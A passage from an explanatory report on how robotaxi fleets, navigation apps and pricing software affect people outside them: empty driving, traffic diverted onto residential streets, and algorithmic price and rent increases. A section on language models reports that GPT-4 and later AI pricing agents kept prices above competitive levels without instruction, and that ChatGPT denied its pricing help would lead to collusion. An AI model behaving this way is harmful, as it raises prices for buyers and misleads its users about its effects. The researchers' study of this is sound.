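| Ride-hailing, Denver, 2016 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 30% |
| The same, with the drive home | 7.0 | 4.9 | 41% |

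The per-trip figures for Toronto are approximate because they combine a typical day's distance with the year's total trips. Still, the three services drive almost the same distance empty for each passenger they pick up, and Waymo has the highest empty share because its rides are the shortest. The empty share is therefore a poor measure of how well an operator dispatches its cars, and a company could meet a cap on it by favoring long rides.

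Waymo's total also seems to include something like a commute. Abdelhalim told Streetsblog California that robotaxis have to spread out across the service area from a depot, whereas human drivers are already spread out because they start from home. Waymo does considerably better per trip than the Denver figure that includes the drive home, and about the same as the figure that excludes it.

Other American estimates of the empty share are mostly close to 40%. In a study of six regions, summarized by the research database Urbanism Next, Uber and Lyft drivers had a rider for 54–62% of their miles. They drove about a third of their miles between passengers and 9–10% on the way to a pickup. A 2019 City of Chicago report gives 40% for the Chicago area, based on a study that Uber and Lyft commissioned.

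San Francisco's official estimate was only 20%. According to Henao and colleagues, it was this low because it counted the drive to the pickup as part of the passenger's ride and left out trips that began or ended outside the city, such as those to the airport.

### Whether density reduces empty driving

The argument for empty driving is that it shortens riders' waits, and that a company needs less of it as its fleet becomes denser. Empty driving does shorten waits, as the invented district shows, and Waymo gave much the same reason for its cars' presence on the dead-end street in Atlanta.

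Theory also supports the second part. Suppose the district gets twice as many cars and keeps 32 idle instead of 16. The pickup time falls from 5 minutes to about 3.5, and the fleet serves 544 trips an hour, 8% more per car than before. Castillo and colleagues derive this advantage of scale from the same equation.

The share of miles that Waymo's vehicles drive empty has been flat since mid-2025. David Zipper, a transportation writer at Bloomberg, told Streetsblog California that industry insiders had assured him empty driving would fall "to very low levels" with robotaxis. As Waymo's service grew by an average of 15% a month, pickup miles declined, as the theory predicts, but waiting and repositioning miles did not. Rides have also been getting longer since mid-2025, so empty miles per trip can't have fallen by much in that time and may have risen.

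Waymo kept expanding into areas where it has few cars, which may have offset the gains in its older areas. If so, the share of empty miles should fall again once the company stops expanding. The other possible explanation is uneven demand. If 100 people ride downtown in the morning and only 60 ride out, 40 cars have to leave empty or find somewhere to wait. With ten times as many riders, 400 cars have to do the same, so the number per trip stays constant however dense the fleet becomes.

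Lopsided demand seems to explain the waiting miles better than expansion does, because expansion should also have lengthened the pickup drives, and those kept getting shorter. Figures for San Francisco alone would help settle the question, since Waymo has operated there the longest, but the public reports don't list them separately.

Total empty miles matter more to other road users than empty miles per trip. The drop from 5.1 to 2.8 per trip is a 45% reduction, but if trips grow 15% a month, the additional trips cancel it in a little over four months. Those trips also give more people rides, so a city can't judge from the total alone whether it is worse off.

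### What riders would have done instead

A fleet's effect on traffic is the miles it drives minus the miles other vehicles would have driven without it. A Waymo trip with a 3.6-mile ride and 2.8 empty miles, for example, adds 2.8 miles if the passenger would otherwise have driven their own car, or slightly less if they would have had to look for parking. It adds all 6.4 miles if they would have walked or caught a bus that was running anyway. It adds almost nothing if they would have called an Uber, because a human driver covers about as many empty miles per trip. If a friend would have driven them there and gone home again, the trip saves 0.8 miles.

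In Denver, 311 passengers told Henao and colleagues how they would have traveled without Uber and Lyft. Ride-hailing led to about 83.5% more driving than those passengers would otherwise have caused. *Ride-Hailing Drastically Increases Vehicle Miles Traveled* (Brasuell, 2021) reports that Bruce Schaller, a transportation consultant, estimated the increase at 97% in Chicago, 114% in New York and 118% in San Francisco. These percentages measure all the added driving, not just empty miles, relative to the driving that ride-hailing replaced, so they can exceed 100.

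The answers to such surveys depend on who gets asked. In Chicago, 48% of transit riders who also used ride-hailing said they would otherwise have taken a bus or train, but the survey left out people who never use transit. For robotaxis, the important unknown is how many passengers would otherwise have used Uber or Lyft. The complaint by Atlanta's drivers suggests that some would have, and to that extent Waymo's empty miles replace theirs instead of adding to them.

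### Ride-hailing and traffic in San Francisco and Austin

Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, estimated how much the additional cars slow everyone down in San Francisco, which surveys can't show. They compared 2010, when there was hardly any ride-hailing, with 2016. For six weeks, they collected the positions of available Uber and Lyft cars every few seconds. A car disappeared from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off, so they could reconstruct the trips. They estimated what would have happened without ride-hailing using the city's planning model, which predicts traffic from population, jobs and changes to the roads.

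Weekday delay rose by 62% between the two years, compared with an estimated 22% without ride-hailing. Average speed fell from 24 miles an hour to 20.9, but would have fallen only to 22.9 without ride-hailing. Each ride-hailing car on a street replaced only about 0.31 other cars. Stops also slowed traffic. Each pickup or drop-off on a major street disrupted the curb lane for about 145 seconds, more than twice as long as a passenger typically needs to get in or out.

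By these figures, ride-hailing accounted for 44% of the growth in miles but 64% of the growth in delay. Many of its cars were on downtown streets that were already crowded. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, which employed several of the researchers, puts the share of delay at 51% in *TNCs and Congestion* (2018). Any such split is partly a convention, because delay rises so steeply with traffic that whichever cars are added to the calculation last appear to cause most of it.

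Uber's representatives argued that deliveries and tourism could explain the slowdown. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that tourism could have added at most about 1% to trips within the city, but they had no data to rule out deliveries. They did find that traffic worsened more than expected on the streets and at the hours with the most ride-hailing. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because delivery vans and ride-hailing cars may well crowd into the same places. The study also estimates the effect of ride-hailing as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the delay empty cars caused.

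An earlier study by Li and colleagues found the opposite, that congestion fell in American urban areas after Uber arrived. It used annual averages for whole metropolitan areas and recorded only whether Uber was present. Erhardt and colleagues object that such averages can hide a slowdown downtown and that the study didn't account for how much people used Uber. Their criticism is persuasive because, according to Urbanism Next, Uber and Lyft made up only 1–3% of all miles driven in the six regions but as much as 13.4% in San Francisco County.

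Austin provides a cleaner test because Uber and Lyft left the city for a reason unrelated to traffic. They left in May 2016, after 56% of voters rejected their proposal for looser rules, so the economist Matthew Tarduno could compare the roads just before and just after. According to BSI Economics' *Uberralenti?*, he found that the companies had slowed traffic mainly in the middle of the day, and that the lost time was worth about as much as the service was to riders. This result is far less damning than San Francisco's, although the riders who benefited were not necessarily the people who lost time.

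The Austin comparison may understate the effect of ride-hailing as a whole, because other services moved in when Uber and Lyft left. One of them, the nonprofit RideAustin, released records of more than 1.49 million trips made from the following June to April. Henao and colleagues conservatively estimate that 49% of its miles were empty, counting drivers' commutes.

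## Navigation apps: the fastest route for each driver and the traffic that results

Navigation apps mostly change where existing cars go, whereas ride-hailing adds cars to the road. The apps show each driver the route that should take the least time, but those routes can slow other drivers down or fill a quiet street with traffic.

### How an app chooses a route

An app first estimates how long each stretch of road takes to drive. It collects locations and speeds from its users' phones and combines them with records of how traffic usually moves at that hour. It then looks for the path $p$ to the destination with the lowest total

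$$\sum_{e \in p} t_e$$

where $t_e$ is the estimated time on road segment $e$. A map of the San Francisco Bay Area has about a million segments, so routing programs do part of the search in advance to answer each request quickly.

The total travel time for a route can be wrong even if the estimate for each part is right at the moment of departure. If a driver leaves at 5:00 and reaches the freeway at 5:25, the trip depends on the freeway's speed at 5:25. Bagabaldo (2024), in *Navigating Urban Traffic*, distinguishes instantaneous travel time, which is the sum of current times, from experienced travel time, which is the time the driver will actually spend. To estimate experienced travel time, an app has to forecast traffic, which depends partly on where the app sends other drivers.

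The app recalculates the route during the trip. Companies keep their exact rules private, but *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane, 2022) simulates traffic using plausible ones. In the simulation, a car checks its route at most once every five minutes. If congestion adds more than two minutes or 20% to the time the route would take on empty roads, whichever is greater, the program searches for another route. The car switches only if the new route saves more than two minutes or 20% of the remaining time, whichever is greater, so a driver with 30 minutes left switches only to save more than six minutes.

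None of these steps includes the delay that the driver will cause. By the planners' formula, a trip on the 10-minute road at capacity takes 11.5 minutes and adds a total of 6 minutes to other people's trips. If an empty side road takes 13 minutes, the app recommends the busy road, although that trip takes 17.5 minutes of people's time instead of 13.

### Diversion onto local streets

When a freeway jams, a parallel street is often faster, but drivers used to need local knowledge to find it. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) models what happens when apps supply that knowledge. Its simulated Los Angeles has two groups of drivers. App users take the quickest route, while the others know little about small roads and prefer big ones. The researchers then increase the share of app users.

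Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) quotes a passage reporting that apps could add 340,000 vehicle miles per hour to local roads, a threefold increase, while traffic on high-capacity roads falls by only 10%. The percentages differ so much because local roads carry little traffic to begin with, which means a shift that freeway drivers barely notice can greatly increase traffic on a side street.

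A small share of drivers using apps is enough to cause the shift. Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services*, simulated the I-210 freeway near Pasadena and two parallel roads, with 27,500 vehicles an hour. Without apps, most drivers stayed on the freeway even though the parallel roads were faster. Once about 17% of drivers used an app, all three routes took the same time. This is the user equilibrium, so additional app users had no reason to leave the freeway. Far more than 17% of American drivers already use a navigation app.

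*The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) examined data from road sensors at two I-210 exits that navigation apps commonly recommended. Between 2013 and 2017, the number of cars leaving the freeway during the evening peak rose by half at one exit and tripled at the other. From 2014 to 2015, evening travel times on four alternative routes rose by about 20%, or roughly five minutes, while the freeway trip stayed at around 15 minutes.

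These sensors count cars without showing where they came from or where they were going, so Cabannes attributes only part of the increase to apps. Local traffic was growing anyway, although probably not fast enough to triple the use of an exit in four years. The freeway also got no faster. Cabannes suggests that new drivers took the vacated space, or that too few cars left to affect such a large road. Either way, people on the side roads lost time without any visible gain for those on the freeway.

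Chan and colleagues simulated a day of traffic across the whole Bay Area, with 19 million trips, and raised the share of cars able to reroute from zero to 100%. Total delay fell at every step, though the gains were small beyond 70%. When all cars could reroute, only 2% of trips did, and these took 16 minutes less on average, a total saving of about 100,000 hours a day. In the morning peak, 7,000 kilometers of local roads received more traffic. Three quarters of that length got fewer than six additional cars, but 110 kilometers became newly congested.

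The time savings in this simulation are probably too high. Simulated drivers without an app take whichever route would be fastest on empty roads, and they never learn to avoid a jam that occurs every morning. Real commuters do learn, so an app would save them less time.

### Concentration on the same few roads

Apps can also crowd drivers onto the same roads, because they tend to give the same route to everyone who requests the same trip. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from the GPS records of private cars and requested routes for them from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of cars following those routes in steps of 10 percentage points, running each step ten times with different cars.

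Route diversity, measured as the number of road segments that at least one car used, rose by about 1% or less at low adoption, then fell once adoption passed a threshold between 25% and 50%. The table shows the results in heavy traffic. The figure of 27% for Florence comes from an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*.

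| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | CO2 per car, compared with no adoption | Share of CO2 on major roads, from no adoption to full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | About 27% lower at 70–80% adoption, then smaller savings | 18% to 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 19–22% lower at full adoption with Google and TomTom; Bing and Mapbox do best at 60–70% | 10% to 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | About 3% lower at the best adoption level, which varies by app; up to 9% higher beyond it | 26% to 34% |

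The difference between the cities seems to depend on which roads the apps favor. In Florence they moved cars to a main road with spare capacity, and in Rome to roads that were already busy. Cornacchia and colleagues repeated the experiment on an artificial street grid. Emissions kept falling even as cars converged on fewer roads when all of them made the same trip, but the savings leveled off when two streams of traffic had to cross in the middle. Using fewer roads is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes a problem where the favored routes meet.

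Like the others, TomTom's fuel-saving option chooses an economical route for each driver separately, so it leaves out the effect of sending many drivers the same way.

Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the apps relied on typical traffic and could not react to the jams that formed in the simulation. A live app would send some drivers around them, which suggests that the simulation overstates how much traffic concentrates at high adoption. The researchers instead expect that concentration would be worse if apps and drivers reacted to each other, but they didn't test this. The simulated drivers without an app are also unusually erratic. The program multiplies the time on each segment by a random number between one and five before choosing their routes, so a two-minute street can look like a ten-minute one. Some of the emissions that apps save may come from correcting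 mistakes that real drivers wouldn't make.

### Switching back and forth on old data

A road that was clear a few minutes ago may fill up because an app has just recommended it. Storch, Schröder and Timme (2020), in *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support*, modeled this with commuters who choose between two roads every day. One road always takes the same time, and the other is faster until too many people use it. The app's data come only from its users' reports, so if no user has taken the second road lately, the app still shows the last jam there.

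Eventually one or two users try the second road and find it empty. The app reports this, and the next day about 70% of its users switch. In the case Storch and colleagues present, this is almost two and a half times what the road can handle, and by their formula the trip takes about 36 times as long as on the other road. Everyone goes back, and the app again has only a bad report about the second road, so it stays empty until someone tries it again.

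The 36-fold delay comes from a steep formula and a choice of only two roads, and real apps get new data within minutes instead of once a day. But a milder version of the problem can occur within a single rush hour. In Cabannes's simulation of the I-210 area, the app knew current and past traffic but didn't anticipate the effect of its own advice. When more than 30% of drivers traveling between the same two places used it, its predictions became less accurate because too many of them took the same recommended detour. The effect was slight, and the app still brought drivers closer to the routes that were best for them.

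Chan and colleagues found little sign of repeated switching in the Bay Area. When 60% of cars could reroute, 98% of those that did changed route only once, and total delay hardly depended on how precisely the program tracked changes in road travel times. Their rule against switching for small gains may have helped, although largely removing it reduced delay further.

In *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics on a transportation network*, Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Fremont, California. App users rerouted during the trip, while other drivers kept to the routes they knew to be fastest. Traffic performed best when 30–60% of drivers rerouted.

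They also treated congestion as an infection that spreads from one road to the next. In such a model, the basic reproductive number is the average number of other roads a jammed road infects before it clears. This number was lowest when 40% of drivers rerouted. The estimates in Bagabaldo's thesis imply about 1.34 with 50% of drivers rerouting and 1.45 with all of them, so having only some drivers reroute had a modest advantage in this simulation.

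Simulated drivers follow fixed rules, while people may learn that everyone else has seen the same information. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2026) tested the effects of giving participants data on past congestion. Informing everyone made outcomes worse at first, but as participants adjusted, informing some or all of them became better than informing nobody. This suggests that overreaction can fade with experience, at least when people see the data and decide for themselves. When drivers follow a recommended route instead, any such adjustment has to come from how the app chooses routes.

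### Savings for users and losses for others

Google's own study, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), looks much more favorable. It simulated Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020, with up to 137,000 trips an hour. The simulation started from routes that people had driven, according to Google's location records. It then picked cars at random, in proportion to the number of navigation requests, and gave each the fastest route based on traffic data updated every ten minutes. These cars saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions. Among those whose route changed, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%.

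All four figures cover only the cars that received advice. The other cars kept their routes, and the study doesn't report whether their trips became longer or shorter. It also excludes trips of more than 20 minutes, to avoid exaggerating the benefit, so a saving of 6.5% is at most 78 seconds per trip. The pandemic had reduced traffic, and the researchers expect larger savings on busier roads. That may be true for users, but each additional car also delays others more on busier roads.

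A navigation app can save its users time while increasing total travel time for all drivers. Suppose an app moves 100 drivers from a freeway to a side road and saves each of them two minutes, or 200 minutes in total. The 600 drivers already on the side road lose 30 seconds each, or 300 minutes. The 1,500 drivers still on the freeway gain two seconds each, or 50 minutes. A study of the app's users would correctly report a saving of 200 minutes, even though all drivers together lose 50.

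The Salt Lake City results don't show that this happened there. Everyone else may have gained too, as they can when an app moves cars from a crowded road to one with plenty of room. Cabannes, who coauthored the Google study and wrote the I-210 thesis, concludes that the overall effect depends on the case.

The effect of navigation apps on traffic depends especially on what drivers would do without them. Cabannes shows this with the road network from Braess's paradox, in which a shortcut can slow everyone down. If drivers without an app know only the route through the shortcut, they crowd onto it and each trip takes 4.25 units of time. If they don't know the shortcut exists, they split evenly between the two other routes and each trip takes 3.5 units. When everyone has an app, each trip takes 3.75 units, half a unit less than in the first case and a quarter of a unit more than in the second.

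The studies make very different assumptions about these drivers:

| Study | Kind of evidence | Drivers without an app | Effect of more app use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai and colleagues | Simulation | Prefer big roads | Traffic moves to local roads |
| Chan and colleagues | Simulation | Ignore congestion | Total delay keeps falling |
| Cornacchia and colleagues | Simulation | Take partly random routes | Traffic moves to main roads; CO2 falls at first |
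| Bagabaldo and colleagues | Simulation | Know the usual fastest routes | Traffic flows best at 30–60% |
| Arora and colleagues | Simulation | Take routes from location records | Users save time; no figure for others |
| Noussair and Qiao | Laboratory experiment | Have no data on past congestion | Worse at first, better later |
| Cabannes | Observed traffic | Unknown | Side roads slower, freeway unchanged |

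In Thai and colleagues' study of Los Angeles, app users leave the big roads that other drivers prefer. In Cornacchia and colleagues' study of Italian cities, the other drivers are given random routes that include scattered streets, and app users leave those streets. The studies appear to contradict each other about where apps send cars, but both could be right for different drivers, such as visitors who stay on the freeway and locals with favorite back roads.

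Studies disagree about whether apps still help when nearly everyone uses one. Chan and colleagues find that they do, but mainly by comparison with drivers who never learn. Bagabaldo and colleagues assume drivers who know the usual traffic, which is closer to how commuters behave, but they simulated only one area. The evidence that a moderate number of app users helps traffic is therefore fairly good. The evidence is weak for increases from 60% to 100% of drivers, which is the range that matters to a city where most drivers already use an app.

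### Noise and danger on quiet streets

Even if apps reduced total travel time everywhere, residents of side streets could still have a valid complaint. Suppose a street that can carry 800 cars an hour normally has 20, and an app sends 300 more down it, saving each driver three minutes, or 15 hours in total. By the planners' formula, driving down the street takes less than half a percent longer than when it is empty, so hardly anyone is delayed. But a car now passes every 11 seconds instead of every three minutes, which matters to anyone who lives there, crosses on foot or backs out of a driveway.

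Cabannes distinguishes between the number of cars a street can physically carry and the number planners intended for it. The intended number is much lower on a residential street because it allows for noise, air pollution and safety. An app that uses only travel times treats the unused physical capacity as available. To correct this, the operator's formula would need terms for noise, pollution and the risk of crashes, as well as the value of other drivers' time.

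The evidence for these harms consists mostly of individual cases. In 2017, Leonia, a small New Jersey town beside congested highways, had so many diverted cars that residents couldn't get out of their driveways, according to the earlier version of the Italian study. The town later restricted access for outsiders. Cabannes also cites a death on a road in Leonia and several crashes on Baxter Street, a very steep Los Angeles street. These cases don't show how many more crashes occur because of apps. To learn that, researchers would have to compare crash records on affected streets with those on similar streets that apps don't recommend.

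Detours sometimes hurt drivers too. In October 2024, people following Google Maps around a highway queue in the Italian mountains got stuck in the villages along the detour. An app company has its own reason to prevent detours that delay drivers, but much less reason to prevent one that helps drivers but harms the people who live along it.

Traffic kept on main roads still harms the people who live beside them. In the Italian simulations, major roads made up about 6% of the network but accounted for up to 36% of the emissions when everyone used an app. Cornacchia and colleagues note that the neighborhoods along these roads are often on the edge of the city, and more traffic there could deepen existing inequalities.

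## Pricing software: how rents and other prices rise beyond its users

Pricing software recommends or sets what a landlord, petrol station or online shop charges. It affects outsiders through prices instead of traffic. When it raises one seller's price, competitors can charge more too, so tenants may pay more even if their landlord has never used the software.

Using a single objective for many cars tends to reduce delay, because the cars slow one another and the operator takes that into account. Competing sellers also harm one another when they cut prices, but buyers gain from the cuts. If software serves several sellers and its objective includes the harm to each of them, that objective favors keeping prices high.

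### How a price rise spreads to a competitor

Suppose two sellers with no costs offer similar products, and each sells

$$q = 1 - p + 0.5\,r$$

where $p$ is its own price and $r$ is the other seller's. When a seller raises its price, half of the sales it loses go to the competitor and the other half disappear. Its profit, $pq$, is highest at

$$p = 0.5 + 0.25\,r$$

If both sellers price this way, each charges 0.667. If the first seller's software instead sets a price of 1, the second seller's best reply is 0.75. The second seller's customers then pay 12.5% more, even though it has made no agreement with the first seller and may not know why the first seller raised its price.

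| Situation | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 1.333 |
| First charges 1, second replies | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 1.125 |
| Both charge 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The higher prices partly transfer money from buyers to sellers. They also cause a deadweight loss, because total sales fall by 16% when only the first seller charges a price of 1.

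The first seller earns less by charging 1 alone, so software that served only this seller would not keep doing it. If both sellers charge 1, they earn the highest joint profit possible. Charging more than the competitive price can also be profitable when the software serves several sellers but not all of them. Suppose there are three sellers, and each sells $1 - p$ plus a quarter of the sum of the other two prices. Competition again leads to a price of 0.667. If two of them use software that maximizes their joint profit, they charge 0.783, and the third seller's best reply is 0.696, or 4.3% more than before. The two users earn 3.4% more profit, and the third seller earns 8.9% more. A landlord without the software therefore has no reason to object to it, even though the landlord's tenants pay higher rents.

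### Faster reactions and shared data

Software can change prices by reacting faster to demand, using competitors' data, learning to punish price cuts, or repricing more often than competitors do, and only some of these involve anything like a cartel.

A landlord who reviews rents once a year may keep asking last year's rent after demand has fallen, leaving flats empty. Software that tracks vacancies lowers the rent sooner, which fills the flats, and raises it sooner when demand recovers. A landlord could do this without any information about competitors, and it makes the market work better both when demand falls and when it recovers, although tenants mainly notice the increases.

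When landlords share a pricing vendor, its software also uses data from other landlords. The largest such vendor is RealPage, whose product YieldStar recommends rents for apartment buildings. According to the company's description, quoted in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), YieldStar first uses a building's own rents and vacancies to determine whether the rent should go up or down. It then uses pooled, anonymized rents from many sources to estimate how strongly renters would react, and bases the size of the change on that estimate.

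Pooled data can raise rents without any coordination. A landlord who receives five applications in a week may just be lucky, but if the data show that every building nearby is equally busy, demand has probably risen. Raising the rent then makes sense even for a landlord who competes hard. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, call this the information effect and set out to separate it from a collusion effect, in which the software holds rents above the level each landlord would choose alone. Both effects involve the same vendor and the same data, so evidence that landlords share data does not show which effect is raising rents.

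### Algorithms that learn to punish price cuts

If both sellers in the example charge 1, each earns 0.5 per period. One of them could earn 0.563 in a single period by cutting its price to 0.75. But if the other then charges the competitive price of 0.667 for the next two periods, the seller that cut its price can earn at most 0.444 in each. It loses a total of 0.111 over those two periods, which is more than the 0.063 it gained. High prices can therefore last if each seller expects this punishment.

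Algorithms can learn to do this without instructions, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much profit each action is likely to bring. In their main experiment, two sellers could choose among 15 prices, and each algorithm remembered only the two prices of the previous period. This gives 225 possible situations with 15 actions in each, or 3,375 entries. After every period the algorithm updates one entry:

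$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the pair of earlier prices, $a$ is the price the algorithm chose, $\pi$ is the profit it earned, and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight new experience gets, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. The algorithms start by choosing prices at random and gradually settle on those with the highest entries.

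The last term makes punishment possible. If the competitor answers a price cut with its own, the first cut leads to a situation with low future profits, which lowers the table entry for cutting. The algorithm then cuts less often, even though nobody programmed it to expect retaliation.

The algorithms' profits were 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist who owned both sellers would earn. To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically reduced the discounted profit of the algorithm that made it by 3–4%.

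Two checks count against the possibility that prices were high because the algorithms learned badly. Profits stayed close to the competitive level when the algorithms had no memory and so could not punish anyone. The profit figure dropped from over 80% to 16% when they gave little weight to the future. Both results are consistent with sellers keeping prices high because they expect retaliation.

The extra profit fell as the number of sellers rose, from 85% of the maximum with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

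Slow learning is the main objection to applying these results to real markets. In one typical setting, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. Prices rose well before that point, however. A company could also train its software in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble the actual market and competitors. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that newer learning algorithms can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly changes. In 36% of the simulations, they had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In most of the others, a cut would have been profitable, but only by hundredths of a percent.

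The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites experiments in which Q-learning doesn't lead to collusion, for example when the algorithms keep trying enough random prices. Research on Q-learning shows that software can learn to punish price cuts, but not that the software in use today does.

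### When one seller reprices faster

Prices can also rise without punishment or shared data, just because one seller reacts faster than the other. Suppose the first seller in the example sets its price every Sunday, while the second has software that replies within the hour. The first seller knows that its competitor will answer a price cut with its own almost at once, so it has less to gain from cutting. If it takes that reply into account, its best price is 0.714, and the fast seller's reply is 0.679. Both prices are above the 0.667 of ordinary competition, and both sellers earn more. The fast seller charges less than the slow one and earns more.

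Brown and MacKay (2023) make this argument in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. They recorded the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers changed prices within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so early every Sunday morning. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed a price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

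The order of the prices fits the theory, but the size of the gap is harder to explain by speed alone. In the two-seller example, the slow seller charges only 5% more than the fast one. Retailers that update weekly may differ in other ways, such as having customers who don't compare prices. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the data and estimated that average prices were 5% higher than if all five retailers had set prices at the same time. Profits were 10% higher, and buyers lost 4% of the benefit they got from these products.

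Rules that depend on a competitor's price can also go wrong for the sellers. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon booksellers who used such rules. The first charged 0.9983 times the second's price, and the second charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and a book about flies eventually cost nearly $24 million.

Laws against cartels are poorly suited to dealing with repricing speed, because each retailer responds as profitably as it can to the prices it sees, without agreeing to anything or threatening anyone.

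### Language models as pricing agents

Language models can set prices without years of practice in a particular market. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, according to Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed two GPT-4 agents in the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The competitive price in this market is 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.92. In each of 300 periods, each agent received its own earlier notes and up to the last 100 periods of its sales, its profits and both sellers' prices, then chose a price. The agents could not communicate and were not told that their competitor was a computer program.

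Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. Both made maximizing long-run profit the agent's top priority. The first set repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the second added that a price below the competitor's usually leads to more sales. Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The average price with the second set was 1.69.

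Some of the agents' notes mentioned avoiding price wars, which might explain why they priced above the competitive level. A model's explanation doesn't always match what drives its behavior, so Fish and colleagues tested the connection. They returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. The notes therefore affect prices, but these shifts are small compared with the 0.22 by which even the agents with the milder instructions exceeded the competitive price. Avoiding price wars is probably only part of the reason for the increase.

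The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker than in the Q-learning experiments. After a competitor cut its price by a dollar, an agent with the profit-focused instructions cut its own by about 10 cents in the next period, and an agent with the other instructions cut its own by about 2 cents. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with punishment, but it is also consistent with ordinary competition, because a seller in the two-seller example lowers its price by 25 cents for every dollar its competitor cuts.

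Later tests also produced high prices. In February 2026, two agents running on GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79 when given the profit-focused instructions. Fish and colleagues also report a tendency to charge high prices, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google. A merchant could end up charging such prices without wanting to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its help with prices would lead to collusion with other sellers, it answered no.

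All of these experiments involve two sellers, and most use the same model on both sides. Keppo and colleagues varied this with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning algorithm | 2–8% |
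| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between the sellers mostly weakened the effect, and with five sellers it nearly disappeared. Renters in a large city usually have far more than five landlords to choose from, so independent pricing agents that each learn to keep prices high probably don't explain high rents. But a common vendor can remove the differences that kept prices down in these experiments, because its clients use the same program and data, and it may give them all the same objective. Its software can also set prices for hundreds of landlords as if they were a few large ones.

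### Rents in buildings that use the software

The most detailed study of rents, by Calder-Wang and Kim, covers more than 37,000 buildings in the 50 largest American rental markets from 2005 to 2019. These contain about half of the country's market-rate apartments in such buildings. Calder-Wang and Kim identified users of the software from conference surveys and vendors' marketing materials. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings, containing a third of the apartments, used it.

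Calder-Wang and Kim first compared buildings that used the software with non-users in the same metropolitan area and quality range. Users charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies during the recession that accompanied the global financial crisis, but charged higher rents and had more vacancies during the recovery. The results were similar when the researchers predicted each building's adoption from what its management company did in other cities, a method that reduces the risk that local conditions caused both the adoption and the rent.

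The recession result is good evidence that the software reacts faster to demand, since a cartel would have no reason to cut rents more than its competitors. The recovery result is ambiguous because it could come from faster reactions, from coordination, or from software that merely helps each landlord take full advantage of its own building's appeal.

To distinguish the effects of faster reactions from those of coordination, the researchers compared users of the software in neighborhoods with different levels of adoption. If many nearby landlords cut rents quickly in a downturn, less demand is left for each user, so both rents and occupancy should fall. In an upswing, both should rise. Under coordination, landlords would instead raise rents and accept lower occupancy.

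| As more buildings in the neighborhood adopt | Users' rents | Users' occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Faster reactions in a downturn | Fall | Fall |
| Faster reactions in an upswing | Rise | Rise |
| Coordination | Rise | Fall |
| What Calder-Wang and Kim found | Rise | Fall |

Higher costs could produce the same pattern. If buildings became more expensive to run in neighborhoods where many landlords used the software, landlords would raise rents and lose tenants even without coordinating. Calder-Wang and Kim could not observe these costs, so they used a conduct test.

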